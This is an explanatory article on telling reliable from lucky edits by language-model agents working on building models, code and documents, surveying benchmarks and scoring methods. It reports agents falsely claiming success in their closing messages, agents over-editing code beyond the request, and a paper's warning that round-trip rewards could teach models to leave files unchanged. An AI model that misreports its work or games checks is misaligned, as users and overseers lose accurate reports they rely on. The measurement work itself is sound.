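# Telling reliable edits from lucky ones when evaluating language-model agents that change structured files

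## Structured files, edit requests and three ways to be right by luck

A language-model agent is a language model together with the tools and program through which it acts. People ask such agents to edit source code, database schemas, building models and ledgers, where one wrong line can break others. A checker, a program that tests whether the edited file meets a stated condition, can often confirm that a particular edit is correct, but not that the agent would get the same edit right again or on a slightly different file. Evaluating editing agents therefore involves determining whether a correct result reflects a dependable ability.

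### What makes a file structured

A structured artefact is a file whose parts have defined types and relations. In a building model, for example, a door is an object of a certain type that fills an opening, the opening belongs to a wall, and the wall bounds a room. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works with such models in the Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open data standard for buildings. Moving a wall in one of these models may require moving its openings, doors and windows and updating the boundaries of the rooms beside it, while every unrelated object stays unchanged. Some relations are hard to see. For instance, two walls may share one stored point, so an edit to one shifts the other.

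A request can also have more than one right answer. IFC permits an opening to remain after its door is deleted, so an instruction to delete a door needs to specify what happens to the opening. And an edit can look right but be invalid as an engineering file. *BIM-Edit* (2026), a benchmark for editing building models, found that this was frequently true of visually plausible edits.

Take an invented example, a data model of 40 lines for a small shop. The request is to rename the field `code`, which belongs to the type Product, to `sku`. Exactly three lines must change, the definition and two references to it:

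```
 4   field code : text           (in Product, the definition)
17   item -> Product.code        (in OrderLine, a reference)
29   item -> Product.code        (in StockCount, a reference)
```

The other 37 lines must stay as they are. An agent that changes only line 4 leaves two references to a field that no longer exists.

This job doesn't require a language model. The rename command in a programming environment already updates a selected element and its references, as Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026) note in *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*. The example is useful because its right answer is beyond dispute, but real requests are vaguer. In one change to Apache Flink, an open-source data-processing system, a developer renamed the concept JoinHint to QueryHint in 24 program elements across 39 files but left public methods such as getAllJoinHints unchanged.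 When Bellur and colleagues gave this task to the coding agent Claude Code, running the since-superseded model Claude Sonnet 4.6, it renamed 6 of the 24 elements.

### How an agent edits, and why two runs differ

The surrounding program sends the language model the request and a description of the tools. The model replies with text that may include a tool call. The program executes the call, appends the result and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool or the loop reaches a limit. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the only tool runs code against the building model, changes persist only if the code calls a commit function, and the limit is 20 rounds.

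Coding agents often have an edit tool instead. The model quotes the passage to be replaced, and the tool searches the file for it. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), requiring an exact match causes most agent errors in practice, because the model's copy differs from the file in trailing spaces or indentation. The paper proposes trying a series of progressively looser matchers. More edits then succeed with the same model, so a score always measures the model and its tools together.

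Below, a task is one starting file with one requested change. A run is one independent attempt by the agent at a task, starting from a fresh copy of the file.

Two runs of the same task can produce different files, and sampling is the most familiar cause. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one; at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely. Once one token differs between two runs, the model computes every later probability from different text.

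Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and found that runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. One of their cases shows that this early divergence can affect whether a run succeeds. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class of Django, a web framework. Two runs of the same agent, both at temperature 0, shared their first 93 tokens. The agent then proposed to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched only one file, whose path it had assumed, and later inserted the method where it broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

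Two runs can differ even at temperature 0. The AI laboratory Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the effect to rounding. Computer arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order inside a model depends on how many requests the server handles together, which depends on what other users are sending. In a test of 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, the laboratory got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on the number of simultaneous requests, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower.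 Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. Tools add further variation, for instance when a command times out in one run and finishes in the next.

The first point where two runs diverge does not necessarily decide the outcome. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each kept to the tools that most successful runs use. There was no detectable difference halfway through, and the gap became significant only after three quarters of the run. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. These results are compatible with early divergence, since the wording of two runs can differ immediately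 while the consequences build up slowly.

Perfect repeatability would not make an agent dependable either. An agent with all randomness removed returns the same file every time, but that file may be wrong, and a trivial rewording of the request may produce a different one.

### Success probability, and two agents with the same average

The success probability is the share of runs on a given task that would succeed if the agent were to run without limit. It belongs to an agent and a task jointly, and no finite number of runs reveals it exactly. Writing pᵢ for the success probability on task i, the average over N tasks is

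(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

This average doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on each task. Two hypothetical agents could both average 50% on ten tasks if agent A always succeeded on five and never on the other five, while agent B succeeded half the time on each task.

To a user they are quite different. A pass by agent A on some task guarantees another pass on that task, so the user can learn which five jobs to hand over. A pass by agent B leaves the next attempt a coin toss, and every edit needs review. The chance that two runs on the same task both succeed, averaged over the ten tasks, is 50% for A and 25% for B. (The measure pass^k extends this to k runs.)

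Actual agents lie between the two. The data Lee analysed cover 22 models on 108 tool-use tasks, with three runs each. Of 2,286 pairs of model and task, 12.5% succeeded in all three runs, 65.0% failed in all three and 22.5% gave mixed results. The mixed share would be zero if every pair behaved like agent A and 75% if every pair behaved like agent B. The measured share is nearer to A, but for a sizeable minority of pairs, success did vary from run to run. Three runs are too few to detect occasional failures reliably, however. A pair with a success probability of 0.9 would pass all three about 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729) and so count as one that always succeeds.

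### Three kinds of accidental correctness

Agent B passes only when a run happens to go well. Suppose an agent given the 40-line data model always updates lines 4 and 17 but updates line 29 in only half its runs. Those runs produce a perfect file, and any one of them looks the same as the work of an agent that never misses. Repeating the task can reveal the difference. Whole benchmarks need repeated runs too, because the single-run scores that Bjarnason and colleagues obtained over all 500 issues varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used.

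Repeating a test doesn't help when the test is too easy to pass. Suppose the checker for the rename confirms only that every reference points to an existing field. The untouched file then passes on every run. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules, had a similar problem. In some of its airline tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state of the database is the same as the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, regardless of how many successful runs are required.

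A baseline, the score that trivial behaviour earns, exposes such a test. Some benchmarks now publish one. In *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on delegated everyday tasks, a do-nothing agent succeeded on 0 of 397. Other trivial behaviours are worth testing too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-extraction benchmark on which two leading models each scored 97.5. A fixed script with no language model scored 96.8, because the surrounding program already handled retries, paging and the removal of duplicates.

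In the last case, the test is sound and the result is right, but the method is wrong. The letters "code" occur only on lines 4, 17 and 29 of the invented data model, so an agent that replaces them with "sku" everywhere, ignoring types and references, produces the correct file. If the shop's customers had a `postcode` field instead of `phone`, the same method would wrongly rename it `postsku`.

Software testers call this coincidental correctness: a defective program gives the correct output even though the defective part ran. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program meant to return the median of three numbers x, y and z, in which one line assigns y where it should assign x. The program correctly returns 3 for the input 3, 3, 5, because x and y are equal, but it returns 1 instead of 2 for the input 2, 1, 3. A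 faulty result can also pass because the check doesn't cover the part that is wrong. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI chips, regraded 144 submissions and found 85 test sequences that failed within the required 32 steps. In 17 of these, the only error was in stored state, the values a chip carries from one step to the next, so a check of only the outputs over those steps would have passed them.

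A wrong method can give the same result every time, so running it again on the same file won't show that it is wrong. Such consistent errors are fairly common. *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026) tested three models by having them draw software designs repeatedly from the same prompts. It found that the numbers of classes and relationships in Gemini's diagrams varied between runs, while GPT's errors appeared systematic and stayed much the same.

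In this case, varying the task exposes lucky successes that repeating it would miss. The evaluator changes the file or the request in a way that a sound method would still handle, as in the `postcode` example, and checks whether the agent still succeeds. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding distinction between consistency, which is stability when the same task is repeated, and robustness, which is stability when the input or the environment changes.

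The log of a run would show the blind replacement even where the file gives no sign of it. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored the logs of 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", marked by blind retries, repairs that undid earlier progress, missing verification or work done in a jumbled order. The score measures how orderly the work was, so it can flag a sound patch from a disorderly run and miss a mistaken assumption in an orderly one. Logs are therefore best used to pick out the passes that deserve a second test.

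### "By design" is weaker than "by construction"

Here, "correct by design" means success that recurs across runs, exceeds what trivial behaviour achieves and persists when the task changes. "Correct by chance" means success that fails any of these conditions. Both are working labels for what tests can show, and the first should not be confused with two older terms that have stronger meanings.

In software engineering, correctness by construction means developing a program and its proof together. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic form. The developer starts with a triple {P} S {Q}, which means that if condition P holds and statement S executes, then S terminates and condition Q holds. At first S is only a placeholder, which the developer fills in step by step using a fixed set of rules. One rule replaces S with S₁ followed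 by S₂, provided there is an intermediate condition M for which both {P} S₁ {M} and {M} S₂ {Q} hold. Because every rule is sound, the finished program satisfies the original triple. Control engineers use "correct-by-design" in a similarly strict sense. In *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010), it means automatically generating a controller that enforces a formal specification on a physical system.

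Industry uses the term more loosely. At the firm Praxis Critical Systems, Anthony Hall and colleagues gave the name *Correctness by Construction* to a development process combining formal methods, careful requirements and automatic code analysis, with fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code. That claim is about a rate, which makes it closer to what one can establish about an agent. Passing runs are evidence that an agent is reliable, but no number of them proves it. An agent that botches the rename in 3% of runs would still pass a hundred runs in a row about one time in twenty.

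## Deciding whether one edited file is correct

To measure how often an agent succeeds, an evaluator needs a rule for what counts as success. The evaluator can prepare a target file, which shows how the file should look after the edit, and compare the agent's file with it. The evaluator can also write a specification, a list of conditions the edited file must meet, and run a checker for each condition.

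### Target files and specifications

For the rename in the 40-line data model, the two methods are nearly equivalent. The target file has `sku` on lines 4, 17 and 29 and otherwise equals the starting file. The specification requires that the field has its new name, that both references point to it and that nothing else has changed. If the agent writes `field sku: text` on line 4, dropping the space before the colon, the edit is still correct, but a character-by-character comparison rejects the file. Comparing the parsed contents avoids this error.

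The methods can give different results when a request leaves a choice open. Suppose the request is to delete `code` instead of renaming it. The references on lines 17 and 29 can't stay as they are, but the agent could either remove them or point them to another field that identifies a product. A target file contains only one solution, so the comparison marks the other one wrong. A specification can allow both by requiring only that no reference points to a missing field. It can also prescribe one of them, but then the request should include that requirement too.

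Specifications have the opposite weakness of accepting any wrong edit their author forgot to exclude. If the only condition is the ban on broken references, an agent that deletes all of OrderLine and StockCount passes.

The score also depends on how much of the file it covers. An agent that renames `code` only on line 4 produces a file that matches the target on 38 of 40 lines, or 95%, but it has made only one of the three required changes. In a building model with hundreds of objects, almost any result, including the untouched file, would score close to 100% over the whole file.

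### Scoring by resemblance to a target

*BIM-Edit*, published in June 2026, uses target files and scores only the changed region. Its 324 tasks divide equally into creating, updating and deleting building elements. Half use small scenes with about 21 elements, and half use realistic buildings with about 615. Some requests give the element's identifier, while others describe it by its position or its relations to other elements. People made every target file by hand, and a second person checked that each request fully determined the edit.

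The scorer lists the differences between the starting file and the target, and between the starting file and the agent's file. It then compares the two lists to produce three scores between 0 and 1.

The geometry score concerns shape and position. The scorer samples points on the surfaces of the edited objects in both files and finds the distance from each point to the nearest point in the other file. If d is the median distance and D is the diagonal of the box that encloses all the points,

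geometry = exp(−5d / D).

A median error of 2% of the diagonal gives a score of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The formula uses a median, so an error that affects well under half of the points hardly lowers the score.

The semantic score compares each object in the target's edit with the agent's matching object. Half the credit is for having the right class (a door rather than a window, for example), and the other half is proportional to the share of relevant properties that agree. The score averages over the target's objects only, so it does not penalize extra objects in the agent's edit.

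The topology score concerns relations, such as which opening a door fills. It is

0.3 × F₁(objects) + 0.7 × F₁(relations),

where F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's changes that belong to the target's edit, and recall, the share of the target's changes that the agent made. If the agent makes both required changes and two needless ones, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F₁ is 0.67. When the target requires no change of this kind, the agent gets 1 for making none and 0 otherwise.

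The final score is the plain average of the three. A task counts as fully solved only if each score reaches 0.98. For geometry, that allows a median error of up to 0.4% of the diagonal, or 4 cm in a box with a 10 m diagonal.

| Model | Average | Geometry | Semantics | Topology | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49.5 | 68.9 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.6 | 59.2 | 35.9 | 47.8 | 3.4% |
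| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 46.2 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 50.1 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 43.9 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 39.8 | 45.2 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.5 | 44.9 | 29.9 | 37.8 | 0.9% |

No model fully solved more than 3.4% of the tasks, and the model with the best average did not solve the most. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 49.5 out of 100 but solved about 5 tasks, whereas Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 11. Gemini passed the threshold for geometry on 40.7% of tasks, for semantics on 35.8% and for topology on 14.5%. It passed all three on 1.5%, close to the 2.1% expected if the passes were independent. Nearly all of its average score therefore comes from files that have something wrong with them.

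*BIM-Edit* reports averages with their standard deviation across tasks, not across runs, such as 49.48 ± 32.72 for Gemini. The benchmark scored one output per task and retried only when a call to the model failed, so the results can't show whether Qwen would solve the same 11 tasks again. They also describe models from mid-2026 or earlier, which newer ones have since overtaken.

An average score can conceal errors, as two of the paper's worked examples show. In the first, GPT-5.4 Pro had to make a wall 0.24 m thick. It answered "Done" and reported changing one dimension of the wall's profile from 4.45 to 0.24. The wall's material had been 0.175 m thick, so the agent seems to have shortened the wall instead of thickening it. The file scored 0.38 for geometry, 0.72 for semantics and 1 for topology, an average of 0.70. It got full marks for topology because the task required no change to relations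 and the agent made none.

In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lengthened a wall to exactly the right size but didn't update its connections to the neighbouring walls. That file scored 1, 1 and 0.47, for an average of 0.82. The average scores for a stub in place of a wall and a nearly finished edit differ by only 0.12.

### Scoring by four conditions at once

Zhang and colleagues use specifications instead. Their IfcGym, released in November 2026, is an environment in which agents edit building models by running code. IfcEditBench is a set of 1,990 tasks on 13 real building projects. Each task has a specification, hidden from the agent, that lists the objects the request is about, the objects that may change, the requested change, and the dependents (objects that must follow the change according to a stated rule).

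Four checkers each return 1 or 0. For each one, the table shows a building edit that fails it and applies the same check to the rename. Each of the four faulty renames fails exactly one check.

| Check | Condition | Failing building edit | Failing rename |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The file opens, has no new schema errors, and the shapes of edited objects can still be built | A storey becomes part of itself | Line 4 reads `field sku : txt`, and no type `txt` exists |
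| Intent | The requested change is present, within a tolerance | A wall moves 0.25 m in the wrong direction | The field and both references become `stock_id` |
| Dependency | Every dependent obeys its rule | A joined wall stays behind, leaving a gap | Line 29 points to Product's `name` field |
| Preservation | Nothing outside the listed objects has changed | An edit to a profile shared by two walls reshapes the second one | The customers' `phone` field becomes `telephone` |

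Strict success is the product of the four results:

s = validity × intent × dependency × preservation.

The strict score is 1 only if all four checks are 1. The four faulty renames would each score 0.75 if the evaluator averaged the checks, but their strict score is 0. The agent that renames only line 4 fails both the validity and dependency checks because it leaves two broken references.

The preservation checker compares every object and every relation in the two files. It must check relations separately because an agent can delete the recorded boundary between a wall and a room elsewhere in the building without altering either object. The checker has no tolerance, so it also fails a file in which an object that the edit should have left alone has the same shape stored in a different form.

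The dependency checker's requirements vary with the file. If a building model records which rooms a wall bounds, some tasks require those rooms to follow when the wall moves. The generator doesn't infer missing records from the geometry, so without them the same rooms must stay unchanged. Some tasks also deliberately require less than a sound building needs. A task may require a wall's doors and windows to move with it but leave its joints to other walls optional, so an edit that leaves a gap at the corner can still get a strict pass. A pass shows that the edit met its specification, which may omit things an engineer would insist on.

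The checkers also need testing. Before a task enters the benchmark, a separately scripted solution has to pass all four checkers, and a deliberately wrong one has to fail. This removes tasks whose checkers accept or reject everything, but it can miss a checker that gives wrong results only on unusual edits.

Zhang and colleagues also used strict success to train two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained both to imitate 19,141 of the strictly successful runs that a larger model, Kimi K3, produced on tasks with synthetic buildings. They then used reinforcement learning with strict success as the only reward. On IfcEditBench, the 9B model's score rose from 16.08% to 79.15% after imitation and 86.78% after reinforcement learning. The 27B model's score rose from 59.35% to 88.29% and then 91.76%. Kimi K3 scored 88.04%, and the next-best model without this training, Gemma 4 31B,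 scored 67.99%.

The training helped most on tasks where one change requires others. On the 100 tasks in which rooms have to follow a moved wall, Gemma succeeded on 38% and the trained 27B model succeeded on all of them. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement stage for the 9B model with a reward for validity and intent alone, strict success was 4.83 points lower.

The test buildings were new to the students, but the task templates and checkers were the same as in training, so the scores measure performance on familiar kinds of work. Each reported score comes from a single evaluation of the model.

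Comparing 91.76% with the 3.4% or the 49.5 from *BIM-Edit* doesn't show that training closed the gap, because most of the difference must come from the tests themselves. Without special training, Gemma 4 31B fully solved 0.9% of the tasks in *BIM-Edit* and 67.99% in IfcEditBench. IfcEditBench gives agents 28 helper functions, including one that adds a door together with its opening, while *BIM-Edit* offers only a general programming library. The tasks and buildings also differ, and satisfying a set of rules is easier than reproducing one particular file to within 2% on three scores.

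Zhang and colleagues ran their students on the earlier benchmark's tasks, where the 9B model averaged 55.19 and the 27B model 56.94. These averages are only roughly comparable with the published table's top score of 49.48, because the researchers didn't have the official scorer and rebuilt it from the paper's description. On two published sets of outputs held out for testing, their scorer came within 2.2 points of the official averages, but its scores for individual tasks were off by about 20 points on average. They don't report how often the students fully solved a task.

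### Checkers make mistakes too

The rebuilt scorer also gives a reason to doubt the 3.4%. According to *BIM-Edit*, a deletion earns full semantic credit when the element is gone. Zhang and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of scoring details, and the one that best matched the published scores gave the credit when the element was still there. If the official scorer works that way, a perfect deletion gets 1 for geometry, 0 for semantics and 1 for topology, so it averages 0.67 and can never count as solved.

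That would make 108 of the 324 tasks impossible to solve, and Qwen's 11 solved tasks would be 5.1% of the remaining 216. In one published case that fits this reading, GPT-5.4 Pro deleted a room and a building practitioner judged the result acceptable, but the official score was 0.67. The reading is still an inference from an imperfect fit. Zhang and colleagues don't draw it, and only the official code could confirm it or rule it out. The solve rates would be very low whether or not it is correct.

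Comparing an edited file with a target also doesn't show why the two differ. In another worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to move a window and its opening by 1 m in the y direction. It added 1 m to the opening's y coordinate, reported success and scored 0 on all three measures. The paper says in one place that the new position matches the request but not the target, and in another that the edit is incorrect. IFC usually stores such coordinates relative to another object, whose axes may not line up with the building's, so either the agent or the target could be wrong.

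Specifications can lead checkers to accept wrong edits and reject correct ones. The practitioner reviewed 30 edits by the trained 9B model, half of which had passed the four checkers, and felt able to judge 21. The practitioner and the checkers agreed on 19 of those. In one disagreement, the checkers accepted a new door in what the specification took to be "the wall on your right", but the practitioner took the phrase to mean the opposite wall. In the other, the agent moved a wall and adjusted the room next to it. The practitioner approved the edit, but the checkers failed it because the file didn't record that the wall bounded the room, so the specification treated the room as protected. These errors came from an ambiguous phrase and a relation missing from the file, but one reviewer and 21 verdicts are too few to estimate an error rate.

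The correct result can still be ambiguous when each task has its own tests, as in the building-model benchmark BIBIMBAP. Zhang and colleagues showed a practitioner two answers to a request to rotate a wall by a quarter turn. The agents had rotated it around different points, and the practitioner found both answers legitimate, but the benchmark's tests scored one 0.67 and the other 0.33.

### Edits that pass and still change too much

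Coding benchmarks usually evaluate an edit by running tests on the program. Tests check behaviour, and typically only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so they may include nothing equivalent to the preservation check.

To measure unnecessary changes in code that passes its tests, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, introduced one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions with known solutions. Reversing the faults is a known minimal repair, which changes a single token in half the tasks. In one example, changing one line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed them, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation and other processing that no test required.

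Their measure counts the tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version of a function into another, divided by the length of the longer version. Calling this distance d, the faulty function C, the minimal repair G and the model's repair M, the excess is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

For a 100-token function with one wrong token, the minimal repair has a distance of 0.01. A repair that replaces 30 tokens has a distance of 0.30, an excess of 0.29 over the minimal repair. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting averaged about that much excess and passed the tests on 82.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had less than a quarter of that excess.

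The request causes part of the problem. When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess over 50 combinations of model and setting fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

A large edit is worth a closer look, but failing it automatically would reject some valid fixes. A reviewer checked 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary changes in 82.3% of the cases that could be decided. The rest of those cases were valid alternative fixes.

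The effect of the extra changes matters more. Among 530 very large passing repairs, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, which mainly make more work for the reviewer. But 34.7% changed the function's outputs, its side effects or how it treats its inputs. If a program relies on the old behaviour, these repairs fail to preserve it, and the tests didn't catch that. The functions in this study averaged only about ten lines, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in large projects.

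### The agent's own report

The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for checking the file. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded runs on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed in its closing message that the action had succeeded.

The share was just under half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Such a check may discourage false reports, but telecom is the only domain that has one, so other differences could explain the gap. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, the share was 75.8%. That figure comes from older models and includes only set-ups in which the agent sometimes reported failure.

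These figures are shares of failed runs, but how far a user can trust a claim of success also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the τ²-bench data, 8,146 runs succeeded. If all of them ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims would be false, or 7%. The best model in *BIM-Edit* succeeds on only 3.4% of tasks. If an agent with that success rate made false claims in the same share of its failures as in the τ²-bench data, and claimed success whenever it succeeded, about 91% of its claims would be false.

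Software set-up tasks show a similar gap between claimed and actual success. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tested agents on 35 combinations of a program-analysis tool and a real project. The agents had to install the tool and run it on the project. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general coding agent, claimed success on every task with two of its models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-nano. Manual inspection confirmed success on 57% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 9% with GPT-5-nano. Agents can also mistake a success for a failure. In one run, the analysis produced the correct three warnings, but an outdated status message led the agent to treat its working environment as broken, and the run was recorded as a failure.

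Having a second model read the log of a run helps only modestly. Advani tested five models as judges and measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 64%. Confident wording swayed the judges, and supplying the full task specification didn't help.

A judge may do better with evidence of what the agent produced. The agent that Bouzenia and colleagues built can't stop until a judge, which is a separate model call, has reviewed a summary of the run and its outputs. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent reported success on 97% of tasks, and inspection confirmed 94%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the judge lowered confirmed success from 89% to 69%, though each version was run only once. Neither study concerns edits to structured files, where a checker can usually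 open the result and test it directly.

### Does strict scoring hide useful work?

An engineer might object that measuring strict success ignores too much useful work. An agent that gives a wall the right size and type but misses one connection has saved somebody time, yet it gets the same strict score as an agent that did nothing.

Strict scores bunch up near zero on hard tasks. The seven models in *BIM-Edit* fully solved between 2 and 11 tasks each, which gives little basis for ranking them. The same problem arises in training. If every attempt at a task fails, a strict reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited how many never-solved tasks entered their training pool. Strict success also becomes harder with every check the evaluator adds. An agent that passes each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, passes all of them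 81% of the time when there are four checks and only 36% of the time when there are twenty.

But an averaged score doesn't measure the time saved either, as the stub of a wall that scored 0.70 shows. In the data model, the file whose line 29 points to the wrong field passes three checks out of four, but the user can't benefit from that without knowing which line is wrong, and a score of 0.75 doesn't identify it. A better answer to the objection is to report the pass rate of each check next to the strict rate. For the trained 9B model, the pass rates were 99.1% for validity, 87.4% for intent, 95.6% for dependency and 98.0% for preservation, so it failed most often at carrying out the request itself. Measuring how long a person needs to finish or repair each file would be better still, but neither building benchmark includes that measurement.

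Measuring reliability also requires a strict yes-or-no verdict on each run, because estimating a success probability means counting successful runs. An average score doesn't give that count, since 0.7 over ten runs could come from seven perfect files and three worthless ones, or from ten files with the same defect.

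## Testing edits by undoing them and by chaining them

A round trip avoids most of the work of preparing a target file or specification for every task. The evaluator asks for an edit, then for its inverse, and compares the result with the starting file.

### How a round trip works

The test starts with a file s. In one session, the model receives s and a forward instruction and returns an edited file t. In a second session, with no record of the first, it receives t and the inverse instruction and returns a file ŝ. The score is the similarity between s and ŝ, from 0 to 1.

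For the 40-line data model, the forward instruction is to rename `code` to `sku`, and the inverse is to rename `sku` to `code`. If the language model accidentally drops line 35 during the first edit, the score falls because the second session can't restore the line when nothing in t shows what it contained.

This test doesn't require anyone to write down what t should look like, but it also leaves t unchecked. A model that returns every file unchanged therefore gets a perfect score. An agent that renames the field only on line 4 does too, because changing line 4 back repairs the two broken references in its edited file. Even blindly replacing "code" with "sku" passes, since it turns `postcode` into `postsku` and the reverse replacement restores `postcode`.

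Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark on chains of such round trips in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They assume that errors rarely cancel, because a model's output is partly random. That is plausible for slips but not for a consistently wrong method like the blind replacement. They also acknowledge that a high score shows only that content survived the round trip, and that a low score doesn't show which of the two edits went wrong.

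Some edits have no inverse because they destroy information, such as deleting `code` or reordering the sections of a document. Laban and colleagues often solve this by having the forward instruction also ask for a record, such as a separate file listing the original order. Their method still can't test requests with many acceptable answers, such as improving the style of a text.

### Did the models attempt the edits?

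Since doing nothing earns full marks, the scores mean little unless the models tried to make the edits. To check this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps from all 19 models they tested, sampled across the whole range of scores. They gave it the instruction, input and output for each step, and it chose one of eight categories, such as "fully executed", "partially executed" or "not executed". It judged whether the model had attempted the edit, regardless of whether the edit was right.

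The judge classed 93.8% of the steps as full or partial attempts. Unchanged files, empty responses and unrelated output made up 3.0%. Even in round trips that scored below 20%, 82.3% of the steps were attempts, so most low scores came from attempts that went wrong.

Partial attempts are more of a concern, because half an edit is easier to undo than a whole one. They made up 16.7% of all steps and 9.5% of steps in round trips that scored 98% or more, so the benchmark probably overstates the models' ability slightly. The check also depends on a language model's judgement, and only a small-scale analysis supports the choice of judge.

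The models had no obvious incentive to cheat. According to Laban, quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, they "do not know whether a task is a forward or backward step". Training on round-trip scores would create one, and the paper warns that a model rewarded this way could learn to leave the document unchanged or to append a copy of the original.

### What DELEGATE-52 measured

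The benchmark, published in April 2026, covers 52 domains, including accounting, subtitles, crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten reversible edits, and some related files that the edits don't need. In one environment, the document is a non-profit's ledger. The forward edit splits it into one file per expense category, and the inverse merges those files in date order.

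A separate program for each domain parses the original and the returned document and compares their contents. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips make up 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't change the score, but writing 800 g lowers it considerably. To test the programs, the researchers deleted parts of documents. Removing K of N blocks had to lower the score to 1 − K/N or less.

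In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. Each model made ten round trips, or 20 edits, always continuing from the file it had last produced. The table gives scores for five of the 19 models. The last column shows what would remain after ten round trips if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Predicted after 10 |
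|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The first three, which were the strongest models tested, lost 25% on average. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. These are losses in similarity, so they don't measure what share of the documents became unusable.

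Results varied greatly by domain. In Python, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% after ten round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains.

The type of damage also differed between models. Deleted content explained 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the loss came from content that was still present but wrong. These errors are harder to notice than deletions because a wrong amount in a ledger, unlike a missing entry, doesn't make the ledger shorter.

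### How errors build up

If a model preserves a share r of the content in every round trip, regardless of what happened before, then a share rⁿ remains after n round trips. For Gemini this gives 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, but the observed score was 80.9%. The other four models in the table also kept more content than the formula predicts.

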